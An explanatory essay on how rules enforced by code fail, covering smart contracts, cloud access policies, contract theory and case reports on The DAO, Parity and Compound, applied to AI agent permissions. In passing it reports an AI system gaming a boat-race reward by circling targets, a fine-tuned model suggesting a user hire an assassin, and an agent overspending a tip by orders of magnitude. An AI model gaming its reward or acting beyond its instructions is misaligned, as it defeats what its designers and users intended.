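# Failures of rules enforced by code: smart contracts, access control, compliance, and what they imply for AI agent permissions

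## What a pre-specified executable policy is and how it can fail

A pre-specified executable policy is a rule that people write in advance and a machine then applies, without a person deciding each case. For example, a car-park barrier lifts once the driver has paid, and a storage setting lets the accounts department open certain files. The alternative is case-by-case judgement, in which a person decides on each action as it comes up, as a bank officer does with an unusual transfer. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands or making transactions. Anyone who puts one to work must write down beforehand what it may do, have a person approve each action, or combine the two.

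Rodrigues (2018), in *Law and the Blockchain*, describes how a court decides which rule fills the gap when something happens that a contract does not cover, or when the parties disagree about a term. A contract that consists only of self-executing code has no such step unless the programmers built in a place for it. A written rule can also leave room for judgement on purpose. Wall (2016), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, gives the example of covenants in business loans, which are conditions whose breach entitles the lender to immediate repayment. Lenders mostly use a breach as an occasion to renegotiate, whereas a program containing only the clause would call in the loan.

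### Where the idea came from

*Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1994) defines a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". The commercial aims of such contracts were to reduce fraud, arbitration and enforcement costs, and the need for trusted intermediaries. Szabo's example was a car bought on credit that runs only for its rightful owner, who proves ownership through a cryptographic exchange. If the owner stops paying, the contract returns control of the keys to the bank, which may well cost less than sending a repo man. Szabo recognized that the contract also had to release the bank's claim after the last payment, and to allow for hardship and for times when the car should not be switched off, such as when it is doing 75 mph on the freeway.

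Szabo's *Smart Contracts* (1996) calls the vending machine the primitive ancestor of smart contracts. A lock or a vending machine makes a breach expensive in advance, whereas a court reacts after the breach. Szabo called these contracts "smart" only because they do more than paper ones, and added that "no use of artificial intelligence is implied".

The phrase "code is law" has another origin and sense, in Lawrence Lessig's writing about the internet. In *The Code Is the Law* (1999), Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, argued that software from Silicon Valley ("West Coast Code") shapes people's liberties online as much as the statutes of Congress ("East Coast Code") do. He granted that the software often worked faster and more cheaply than legislation, but he wanted people to question it as they question statutes, by asking whose interests it serves and whether those who live under it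 can read it.

Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, explained how code regulates. The basic internet protocols move data without regard to who sends it or what it contains, which makes both censorship and policing hard. Engineers can change that by adding a layer that certifies identity. This layer can let a visitor to an adults-only site prove only their age, or it can make them reveal their name and address too. Lessig wanted constitutional values to limit which design people choose. He also thought law was a good remedy for a music program of the day that secretly reported on its users' hard disks. He described regulation by code and warned about it, but he did not say that code should replace law. Some promoters of smart contracts later took the phrase "code is law" in that stronger sense. Wall points out that, if they are right, someone who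 drains a fund through a weakness in its code has done nothing illegal.

### Smart contracts on a blockchain

Szabo's idea has been used mainly on blockchains. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, so that no single operator controls it. On Ethereum, the most prominent platform for smart contracts, a smart contract is a program stored at an address on the blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its coded conditions are met. Ethereum's developer guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, gives the example of a cupcake machine that starts with a stock of 100. Anyone can call the program's purchase function, which checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain, and then adjusts the balances. Only the account that set up the program can refill the machine.

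In this teaching example, a buyer who sends five ether for one cupcake gets one cupcake and no change, because the program has no code to return the excess. It also has no code that lets the owner withdraw money, so all the ether that buyers pay would stay in the contract.

Such slips matter more on a blockchain than elsewhere because programs and payments there are immutable by default, meaning that nobody can edit a program after its release or reverse a payment it has made. *Smart contract security*, also from Ethereum's documentation, describes two ways round this. Developers can split the contract in two, so that one part keeps the balances and forwards every call to a second part that contains the rules. They can then change the rules by pointing the first part at a new address. Or they can include an emergency stop, which lets an authorised account block chosen functions. Using the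 stop is one kind of override, a human act that pauses, blocks or reverses what the code would do or has done. Users then have to trust whoever controls the stop. If the developers provided for neither, the remaining remedy is for the people who run the network to change the record together, as Ethereum's did in 2016 after The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, was drained.

A smart contract cannot look up outside facts. All the computers on the network must reach the same result, and they could get different results if each fetched a price at a slightly different moment. An oracle is a service that obtains such facts (prices, election results, weather readings) and writes them onto the blockchain, so that every computer reads the same data. If the oracle is corrupt, contracts that rely on it will execute on bad data, according to the guide *Oracles*.

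Two further devices limit who can command a contract. A multisig is an account that acts only when a set number of key holders have signed, commonly three of five or four of seven. Each key is a secret number used to produce a valid signature. A timelock is a mandatory delay between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025), a guide from a security firm, recommends using both. With a multisig alone, a malicious instruction can take effect as soon as the last required signature arrives. A timelock gives people time to notice and cancel it, if somebody is watching. Because the delay is harmful in an emergency, the guide also recommends keeping the power to pause a contract outside any timelock and requiring few signatures to use it.

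### Access policies and agent permissions

Outside blockchains, many executable rules are access-control policies, which specify which identity may do what to which resource. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *access control policy*, in one of its definitions, as a set of high-level requirements about who may see information and under what circumstances. It uses a separate term, *digital policy*, for rules that compile directly into machine-executable code. A person or tool has to translate the requirements into code. Cloud services store and apply the coded rules in an identity and access management (IAM) system, where an "identity" may be an employee, a program or a temporary session.

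Policy as code extends this from access to any of an organisation's rules. Staff write the rule in a machine-readable language, and a tool automatically checks whether it is followed. If the rule is that no database may go live without encryption, the tool can block an unencrypted one before release. NIST counts policy as code among the five types of code in a modern cloud application. Compliance as code is policy as code whose rules come from a law, standard or regulation. The programmers did not write these rules, and they cannot reword a statute just because one of its terms is hard to program.

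An agent's permissions are an access-control policy in which the identity is an AI system. They may cover which tools it can call, which folders it can read, which commands it can run and how much it can spend. The usual standard is least privilege, the principle that an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry extends the principle to "processes acting on behalf of users", which roughly describes an agent. Least privilege is harder to apply when the task is open-ended, because whoever writes the permissions may not know what the task will need.

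### Where the failures enter

A rule of this kind goes through intention, wording, code, configuration, inputs, execution and later change. Szabo's car loan example, with some invented details, can illustrate these stages.

The bank intends to recover cars from borrowers who have stopped paying. An *unforeseen case* can arise even at the stage of forming this intention. The code will do what the bank meant, but nobody at the bank thought of the borrower who is on the freeway, or driving someone to hospital, when the deadline passes.

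Next, the bank puts its intention into words, for example that it takes control of the keys when a payment is thirty days late, and a programmer turns the words into code. Suppose the programmer counts the thirty days from the last payment instead of from the missed due date. The car can then lock before the next instalment is due. This is a *translation error*, in which the code does not express what the rule's author meant. Running the code on a blockchain does not correct the error. The glossary entry *Smart contracts* in the journal *Internet Policy Review* points out that performance of the contract depends on the compiled code on the blockchain, not on what the parties expected when they read the source. It also notes that some clauses, such as a duty to act in good faith, cannot be expressed in code.

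Someone must then configure the program by entering which accounts may lock which cars. A bank might save work by letting every branch lock every car. This is *excess permission*, a rule that allows more than the task needs, and it may do no harm for years.

The program also needs inputs, here a feed of payment records. If the feed drops a payment, even a sound rule locks out a borrower who has paid. This type of failure is a *false input*.

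A *compromised approval* occurs when someone uses a valid key, signature or credential they should not have, or when a signer approves something they did not understand. For example, if the command to lock a car needs the bank's key to execute, someone who steals that key can lock the car. The program can check a signature, but not whether the signer understood what they were approving. In 1994, Szabo raised a related concern about "smart fine print", software actions hidden from a party to the deal. A multisig, which requires approval from several signers, reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because attackers can manipulate several people too. Trail of Bits lists cases in which attackers gained control of a multisig.

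The last stage is changing the program after the bank learns of the day-counting mistake. The program is in thousands of cars, and a new version needs the consent of the manufacturer and the other lenders. Meanwhile, cars keep locking early. This is *delayed correction*, in which people know about a fault but cannot change the system in time. *Smart contract security* describes the same problem with Ethereum upgrades, which often need approval from several parties while an attacker is already at work.

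The six types come from sorting the published record, not from a theory, and a single incident can fall under two or three. Sorting also requires knowing what the rule's author meant, which can't be determined from the code alone. If the bank meant to count from the last payment, the early lock resulted from a harsh contract rather than a translation error.

### A folder called reports

Suppose a company keeps its files with AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and wants an agent to summarise its reports. An administrator lets the agent read everything under "reports/" and forbids it to delete anything. In AWS's policy language the two statements look like this, where the star stands for any ending:

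```
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::company-files/reports/*" }
{ "Effect": "Deny",  "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
  "Resource": "*" }
```

Under the rules in AWS's *Evaluation logic*, AWS refuses a request by default, an allow overrides that default, and an explicit deny overrides any allow. The order in which AWS reads the policies makes no difference. In this simple set-up, a request succeeds exactly when at least one allow matches it and no deny does.

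| The agent's request | Matching allow | Matching deny | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read reports/sales.pdf | yes | no | AWS permits it |
| Delete reports/sales.pdf | no | yes | AWS refuses it: explicit deny |
| Read staff/salaries.xlsx | no | no | AWS refuses it: no allow |

The deletion would have failed even without the deny statement, since nothing allows it. But if a colleague later adds a policy that allows the agent to delete files, the explicit deny will override it. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* explains this with a similar example. The salary file has no explicit deny, so a new policy allowing access to "staff/" would expose it to the agent.

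Real accounts are harder to interpret than this one. AWS (2025) lists other layers that affect the decision, including organisation-wide limits, caps on the permissions an identity can receive, and policies attached to the stored resource. Within one account, a resource's policy that names a user directly can allow a request even if the user's own policies contain no allow. The account's root user, its master identity, starts with full access. An administrator who reads only the agent's own policy may therefore misjudge what the agent can do.

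Some weeks later, someone in human resources who is preparing a pay review saves a copy of the salary file as "reports/salaries.xlsx". When the agent asks to read it, AWS permits the request because the path begins with "reports/", as the allow statement requires, and no deny statement matches. Nobody has edited the policy or stolen a password, and AWS has evaluated the statements correctly. The administrator meant to cover the company's reports, but the policy covers every file under "reports/", including the salary file. This is an unforeseen case if the agent's task required every report. If the task required only the sales figures, the grant was too wide from the first day and is better labelled excess permission.

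## Theory: what can be settled before a rule is applied

The colleague who saved the salary file under "reports/" gave the agent access to it without changing the policy. An administrator might want to check in advance that no one can grant access this way. Computer scientists began studying a version of this problem in the 1970s. Economists and lawyers have studied the broader question of how much people can sensibly decide before a case arises.

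### Whether a permission can spread

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled access control as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Subjects count as objects too, so they also have columns. In one of the paper's examples, a program called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets another program, Joe, execute the one and read the other:

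| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | | | own | own |
| Joe | | | execute | read |

Commands change the matrix. A command checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of steps. The six kinds of step are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. The command for sharing a file, for example, checks that the sharer has the "own" right and then enters "read" in the friend's cell. Commands contain no loops and cannot check that a right is absent.

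The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison and colleagues called this a leak, but they did not consider every leak bad, since any useful system lets people share. To make the test informative, they suggested first deleting the subjects that the owner trusts. If we delete Sam, Joe cannot pass on access to Data, because only an owner can share a file. But Joe can still create a new file and enter "read" for it, so the "read" right leaks anyway. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, therefore separated the question of whether a right can appear anywhere from the question of whether a particular subject can gain it over a particular object. The owner presumably cares about the second question.

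Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, which means no algorithm answers it correctly for every system of this kind. Tripunitara and Li showed that the narrower question is also undecidable.

The 1976 proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a table saying what to write and where to move next. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to turn any Turing machine into an access matrix with commands:

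1. Each tape cell that the head has visited becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol written in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject under the head.
3. Each line of the machine's table becomes a command. It checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them, enters the new symbol, and enters the new state one subject to the left or right. If the head moves past the last subject, the command creates another.

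The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the Turing machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. Trying longer and longer sequences of commands will find a leak if there is one, but if there is none, the search may never end.

The proof depends on commands that create subjects, because the tape has to grow. Without them, the matrix can take only finitely many forms. With four rights, two subjects and four objects, there are 2^32 ways to fill it in, or about 4.3 billion. An algorithm can then always decide safety, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. Every real computer limits the number of objects, which makes safety decidable, but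 deciding it can still be hard.

Safety is also decidable if each command performs only a single step. If a leak means that a right appears where it was absent at the start, the shortest route to a position from which a leak can happen takes at most g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1 commands, where g is the number of rights, S the number of subjects and O the number of objects. For four rights, two subjects and four objects, that is 61. (The original paper also counted a right that a subject loses and regains. Tripunitara and Li found that its proof overlooked this case, and repaired the proof.) Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems were "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in which the time needed to decide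 safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

The undecidability theorem is about a general class of systems, and some individual policies can still be checked. Harrison and colleagues compared it with a result about grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can prove that a particular programming language has an unambiguous grammar. The argument above that Joe cannot share Data is a small proof of this sort. However, their paper also describes how to build one particular system for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting position, whether it is safe.

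Even with the theorem, finding out what a subject can do now only requires looking up one cell of the access matrix. Working out what it could do later becomes hard when subjects can create other subjects and pass on rights, as an agent could if it were able to set up accounts. Some later policy languages leave out features so that a program can answer questions like these.

Even a perfect safety test would not have protected the salary file. In the model's terms, saving a file in the reports folder is a command that creates an object and gives the agent the "read" right to it. The test would report a leak for the salary file and for every ordinary sales report. Someone has to say which leaks are acceptable, and they may not have thought about salary files.

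### Cases that contracts leave open

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every possible state of the world, which real contracts almost never do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend delivery if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

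The parties might leave these cases out because they did not think of them, or because drafting the extra clauses would cost more than they were worth. They might also be unable to define "rotten" in a way that a court could check at reasonable cost. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties may expect to know more later and renegotiate, or may prefer to let a court decide once the facts are in. A seller who knows that the field floods may also avoid mentioning floods so that the buyer does not find out.

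A program does something with every input, even if it only rejects it, so it never looks incomplete in this way. If it pays whenever 100 pounds of peas arrive on Tuesday, it will pay even if the peas are rotten. Its gaps are the cases where it does something other than what the parties would have wanted, and nothing in the program identifies those cases.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2016) recalled that in 1983 he and Sanford Grossman wondered why a firm would buy another firm when it could sign a contract with it instead. Their answer, published in 1986 and developed by Hart with John Moore, was that the owner of an asset decides how it is used when the contract does not specify this. Grossman and Hart called this the residual right of control, which ProMarket describes as the right to dispose of an asset in all situations that the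 contract does not explicitly cover.

An invented example shows why it matters who has this right. A printer can spend $60,000 adapting a press to a newspaper's format, which would raise the two firms' joint profit by $100,000 before that cost. The firms can't describe the adaptation well enough to put it in a contract, so they will bargain over the gain afterwards. If the newspaper owns the press, the printer can't use the adaptation for anyone else. An even split gives the printer $50,000, less than the adaptation costs, so the printer doesn't make it. If the printer owns the press, it could use the adaptation to earn an extra $40,000 from other customers. It can then hold out for that $40,000 plus half of the remaining $60,000, a total of $70,000, which makes the adaptation worth the cost.

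According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary of the result, joint profit is therefore highest when ownership goes to the party whose decisions on matters the contract doesn't cover affect that profit most. Oliver Hart explained that this can mean a single owner or several who each control part of the assets.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole later challenged the foundations of this theory. They argued that parties need not describe possible outcomes in advance if they can foresee what those outcomes will be worth to them, because a well-designed contract can give them reasons to report the details truthfully afterwards. According to VoxEU, this argument was why Hart's later work largely left the residual-rights theory aside. His 2024 paper with David Frydlinger, *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, still starts from the premise that complex long-term contracts are inevitably incomplete,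 and proposes that the parties agree on guiding principles. The Maskin–Tirole argument is of limited use for rules carried out by machines, because it does not help an author who failed to foresee an outcome's value and it requires people to report what happened.

Putting a contract into code leaves the residual right of control in place. If a smart contract has a pause function, whoever holds its keys has much of that right. If it has no pause function, whoever gains from the program's behaviour in an unforeseen case keeps the gain, unless a court or the people who run the network intervene.

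The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced part of the problem to language and to the aims behind rules. In a 1958 article he considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this uncertainty at the edges "open texture". He argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly undecided too. Lawmakers who wanted peace and quiet in the park may never have weighed it against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so someone has to make that choice when the case first arises.

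Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in 1958 that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would forbid mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. If Fuller was right, a precise definition of "vehicle" would not be enough. A barrier whose camera detects motor vehicles would treat every arrival consistently, but it would stop both the memorial truck and an ambulance. Unless the programmer decides such cases in advance, the definition will determine the outcome by accident. Programmers may also decide differently from one another, as they did in an experiment on encoding a speed limit.

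### When a detailed rule is worth writing

A rule can still be a better choice than case-by-case judgement. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, gets its content in advance, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, gets much of its content when someone applies it to a case. Rules usually cost more to create. Standards cost more to apply, both for people working out what they may do and for the officials who judge them afterwards. A rule therefore makes more sense for situations that come up often, because the cost of writing it is spread over many cases. For rare or varied situations, it may be cheaper to decide each case as it arises.

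Let W be the cost of writing the instruction, n the number of cases, a the cost of applying it to one case, p the chance of a wrong decision and L the loss from one. The total cost is then

W + n(a + pL).

In an invented example, a shop can spend $20,000 on a detailed refund rule that a program applies for 10 cents a claim, or $1,000 on a short instruction to give refunds where reasonable, and pay staff $8 a claim to apply it. Suppose the program decides 4% of claims wrongly and the staff 1%.

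| Loss from a wrong decision | Program, 10,000 claims | Staff, 10,000 claims | Program is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $21,000 | $81,000 | about 2,400 claims |
| $100 | $61,000 | $91,000 | about 3,900 claims |
| $300 | $141,000 | $111,000 | no number of claims |

The program saves $7.90 a claim in handling but makes three more mistakes per hundred claims. If a mistake costs more than about $263, the extra mistakes outweigh the saving, and the loss grows with the number of claims. A high number of claims is therefore a reason to use the rule only when mistakes are cheap enough or rare enough.

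The 4% figure also depends on customers not choosing their claims to exploit the program's mistakes. Someone who discovers which bad claims it pays can submit only those. Staff can also be fooled repeatedly, but they may become suspicious by the fiftieth identical claim. This matters a great deal for smart contracts, because the code is often public and a single wrong payment can be very large.

Kaplow pointed out, however, that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out how a rule applies to them. A published program could have this advantage if its users can understand it. He also distinguished when a decision is made from how detailed the law is. A rule can list exceptions for ambulances, toy cars and war memorials, so some of the mistakes that people blame on rules come from writing them too simply. A computer can easily apply a long list of exceptions,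 but someone still has to think of each one.

### Deferring to the code

The case for treating code as final relies on much the same considerations. Parties know in advance how the program will run, they save the cost of lawyers and courts, and they don't have to worry that a judge will favour the other side. James Grimmelmann, a law professor and a critic of the idea, described its aim as "private law without a public authority".

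Hinkes gives a more practical reason in *The Limits of Code Deference* (2021). He studied "decentralized ventures", in which people pool money or make joint decisions through smart contracts. A lawsuit over one member's loss could freeze assets belonging to everyone else, including outsiders who had no notice of the dispute. A court might also order someone to stop a program that nobody can stop. Some ventures therefore ask members to accept whatever the code does, which Hinkes calls code deference.

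Hinkes looked at how two DAOs treat the results of their code in their legal agreements. Members of the MetaCartel Ventures DAO promise not to sue over the results of its smart contracts, as far as the law allows, but "exceptional" results count as errors and go to an internal dispute procedure. The LAO treats what its code does as if a majority of members had approved it in writing. Hinkes concluded that, without major legal reform, no such agreement can rule out a lawsuit. These agreements can still make suing less attractive and so produce deference to the code in most cases. MetaCartel's members kept an exception that somebody has to interpret, which in Kaplow's terms adds a standard on top of their rules.

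In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017), Jeremy Sklaroff argued that code removes features of ordinary contracts that save money. Businesses use vague terms because defining everything at the start would be expensive, and they overlook breaches when enforcing the contract would damage a useful relationship. With a smart contract, they must work out many more contingencies in advance and can no longer choose to overlook a breach. This is a strong objection for a long supply contract between two firms, but it has less force for a simple exchange of one token for another, which takes seconds and leaves little to renegotiate.

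Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell argued in *Contracts Ex Machina* (2017) that contract law exists mainly to deal with grievances after the event, and only incidentally to make people perform. A court can ask whether someone signed under threat, had the capacity to agree, or made an illegal bargain. A smart contract can guarantee payment, but that doesn't answer any of these questions. It mostly changes who has to go to court, since the payer must now sue to get the money back.

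Grimmelmann's *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019) questions whether writing a contract in code makes its outcome certain. A program's effect depends on how computers run it, and on a blockchain this depends on which software the participants agree to run. If enough of them switch software, the same code can have a different result, as it did when Ethereum's participants changed the record after the loss of The DAO's funds. Certainty about the outcome therefore depends on people's agreement. The outcome is rarely in doubt, because participants run compatible software nearly all the time. But agreement is most likely to break down after a large and unexpected loss, which is when the parties would most want to know what the outcome will be.

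### Incomplete instructions for AI agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI reward functions, which score a system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. They consider such design mistakes routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers do not think of everything, extra detail is expensive, and existing techniques cannot specify some of what they want.

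Another of their examples is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase later appears in its path and its reward depends only on the boxes, the robot will knock the vase over, whereas a person paid by the box would walk around it. The person's contract doesn't mention vases either, but courts and customs supply implied terms, and the person expects to be charged, sacked or at least embarrassed for breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that AI systems will also need some way to consult norms outside their instructions. They did not think a fixed list of norms would be enough, because breaking the vase would be acceptable if the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people urgently needed.

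Unlike a reward, a permission limits what an agent can do regardless of its goal, but the person writing it has a similar problem. Permission to move anywhere in the room lets the robot go through the vase, while a permission that rules out touching the vase could delay the medical equipment. Agents built on language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, will usually know that people don't want their vases broken. A broad permission is therefore less dangerous for such an agent to have than for the robot in the example, provided the agent acts on what it knows.

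Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that training leaves an agent's goals opaque, so nobody can be sure what it is trying to achieve. They cite a model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, also suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin. They leave open when an agent should fill gaps in its instructions and when it should defer to a person.

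Their analysis of shopping agents considers how mistakes combine across agents, which Kaplow's comparison of average costs misses. In a large market, agents' mistakes need not distort prices if they are independent and average out to zero, but they can if the agents share a bias or somebody manipulates them. Permissions raise the same concern, because if a company copies one permission template to a thousand agents, they all share its gaps.

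If an agent is to defer to someone, that person must be able to decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. A supervisor who may overrule an agent but does not know what the agent is doing has only formal authority. Giving the supervisor better information has a drawback in Aghion and Tirole's model, because an agent that expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. The result concerns human agents with interests of their own, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe its application to AI as speculative.

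Blockchain payments are normally final, so even a well-informed supervisor may be unable to undo a mistaken one. Banks, by contrast, can often freeze an account or reverse a payment, as Marino and Juels (2025) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. They mention an agent that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Their position paper gives examples of such errors but does not measure how often they happen.

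Some control remains. Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges can block some transactions and that issuers of some tokens can freeze them. Among other measures, they propose kill switches for smart contracts that agents create. A kill switch would give its holder part of the residual right of control, but it would not bring back money that had already left the contract.

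## Case reports: smart contracts that did what their code said

A case report reconstructs a single failure, usually from public transaction records, the developers' account and sometimes a court file. In five cases between 2016 and 2026, smart contracts ran as written and people lost money. In a sixth, from December 2026, users have been rushing to withdraw their money before they lose it. The outcomes depended heavily on whether anyone could still intervene.

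### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund with no manager. Investors voted on which projects to back, and the code paid out the money. According to Gerard's *The DAO*, a chapter from a book very critical of cryptocurrency, the fund launched on 30 April 2016, raised over $150 million from 11,000 investors, and held 14% of all ether. Under the fund's terms, as Wall quotes them, the code took precedence over any description of it, and no other document could "add any additional obligations or guarantees" to those in the code.

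On 27 May three researchers called for a moratorium because they expected several features of the fund's design to cost investors money. On 9 June Peter Vessenes published a blog post describing a bug that let people withdraw the same money repeatedly from many Ethereum contracts. On 12 June Stephen Tual of Slock.it, the German startup whose developers had created The DAO, announced that the bug put none of its funds at risk. On 17 June an attacker used the bug to drain the fund.

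The program did two things in the wrong order. To pay a member, it checked the member's balance, sent the money, and only then reduced the balance. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be another program, which runs as soon as the money arrives. That program can request a second withdrawal before the first has finished. Suppose a fund holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker:

| Event | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether left in the fund |
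|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 |
| First request passes the check and the fund pays | 10 | 90 |
| Second request arrives before the first has finished | 10 | 80 |
| Third request arrives before the second has finished | 10 | 70 |
| All three requests finish and set the balance to zero | 0 | 70 |

The attacker has withdrawn 30 ether with a balance of 10. If the program had set the balance to zero before paying, the second request would have failed.

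The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth $77 million at the pre-attack price of $21.50. After the attack, the price fell to $15, which reduced the value to about $54 million. Gerard puts the loss at $50 million and Wall at $53 million, both close to the lower value.

This was both a translation error and a delayed correction. The fund's developers meant members to withdraw their share only once, but the code let them withdraw it repeatedly. The bug became public on 9 June, eight days before the attack, but the participants needed two weeks to agree on a change to the code, so they would have been too late even if they had started that day.

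Some people argued that there had been no theft, because the code was the whole agreement and it permitted the withdrawals. An open letter that claimed to come from the attacker made the same argument, though Gerard thinks it was probably a hoax. Others argued that people would trust Ethereum with any contract only if it let badly written ones fail. The fund's terms give the first argument some support. But Tual's assurance suggests that even the promoters did not believe their code allowed the withdrawals, and it is hard to see how 11,000 investors could have knowingly agreed to them.

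The attacker had moved the ether into an offshoot of The DAO, where the fund's own code held it for several weeks. This happened to give Ethereum's developers time to respond. They first considered having the network refuse all transactions that touched the offshoot. Researchers objected that computers on the network would often have to run a program to find out whether a transaction touched the offshoot, so an attacker could clog the network with long computations that ended there.

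On 20 July 2016 the developers instead released a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that participants must adopt to stay on the same blockchain. The fork moved the money to a new contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most participants adopted the fork, but a minority kept the old rules and called their blockchain Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the ether on that blockchain. Both blockchains still exist.

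Gerard points out that several leading figures at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind Ethereum, were curators of The DAO or had invested heavily in it. Wall objects more generally that people who vote on a dispute may follow their own commercial interests, whereas the parties to most contracts want a disinterested court to decide.

### Parity's shared library

Sixteen months later, customers of Parity Technologies, a company that wrote Ethereum software, also needed a hard fork to recover their money, but they did not get one.

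Parity provided multisig wallets. To save on fees, each wallet held only a customer's ether and forwarded instructions to a shared library, a single program that contained the rules for all the wallets.

Parity had released this library to fix an earlier flaw. In July 2017 a thief took about 150,000 ether by running the setup function, which names a wallet's owners, on wallets that were already in use. The new version allowed setup to run only once, but nobody ran it on the library itself, so the library had no owner. On 6 November a user called devops199 ran the setup function, became the library's owner, and then deleted the library with a function meant for owners. The user later said it was an accident.

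Parity's postmortem reported 587 affected wallets holding 513,774 ether, worth about $150 million at the time. Nobody had stolen the ether, and the customers still had their keys and could produce all the required signatures, but their wallets now passed every instruction to an address that no longer contained a program.

The failure type here is excess permission. The library did not need an owner or a delete function, but its code let the first person to call the setup function become its owner and delete it. According to the postmortem, an outside contributor had recommended in August that Parity call that function itself. The company treated the recommendation as a convenience improvement and planned to address it in a later update. Each customer had required several signatures as a precaution, but one person without any of their keys could disable all the wallets.

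In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed a change to Ethereum that would have restored the library and unfrozen the wallets. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 55% of the vote opposed it and 39% supported it. Ethereum's developers never adopted it, and the ether remains frozen. Opponents did not want to rewrite the record again for one company's customers, and many feared another split. The wallets also held only about half a percent of all ether, compared with the 14% that The DAO had held. It is hard to tell which of these reasons mattered most.

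### Compound and the seven-day wait

Compound, a lending service that runs as a set of smart contracts, had a regular procedure for changing its code, unlike Parity's library. It rewards lenders and borrowers with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on proposed changes. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the service had always split these rewards equally between lenders and borrowers. In some markets the rewards were worth more than the interest, so people were in effect paid to borrow. Proposal 62, which let voters set different rewards for each side, passed unanimously and took effect on 29 September 2021.

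The new code immediately began overpaying some users. Compound calculates rewards from a counter for each market, which starts at a large number and rises as rewards build up. A user's reward depends on how far the counter has risen since the program last paid them. New users should begin at the counter's starting number, but the code tested whether the counter was "greater than" that number when it should have tested for "greater than or equal to". In markets where the counter had never moved, the program therefore counted new users' rewards from zero. None of the voters caught this one-character error in translating the rule into code.

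Any change to Compound, even a pause in the rewards, had to go through a review, a vote and a timelock, which together took at least seven days. A fix passed on 7 October and took effect on 9 October, ten days after the overpayments began. Compound's developers could see the problem throughout, but had no authority to stop it.

Published figures for the loss range from about $80 million to $160 million, mostly because they count different things. The first estimates, of $80 million to $90 million, covered the roughly 280,000 COMP that the faulty program held at the start. On 3 October someone used a function open to anyone to send it about 200,000 more. Blockworks gives a breakdown from after the fix, when a COMP was worth about $300:

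| What happened to the tokens | COMP | Value at $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Users claimed them and gave them back | 163,000 | $49 million |
| Users could have claimed them but did not | 130,000 | $39 million |
| Users claimed them and had not returned them | 200,000 | $60 million |
| Total | 493,000 | $148 million |

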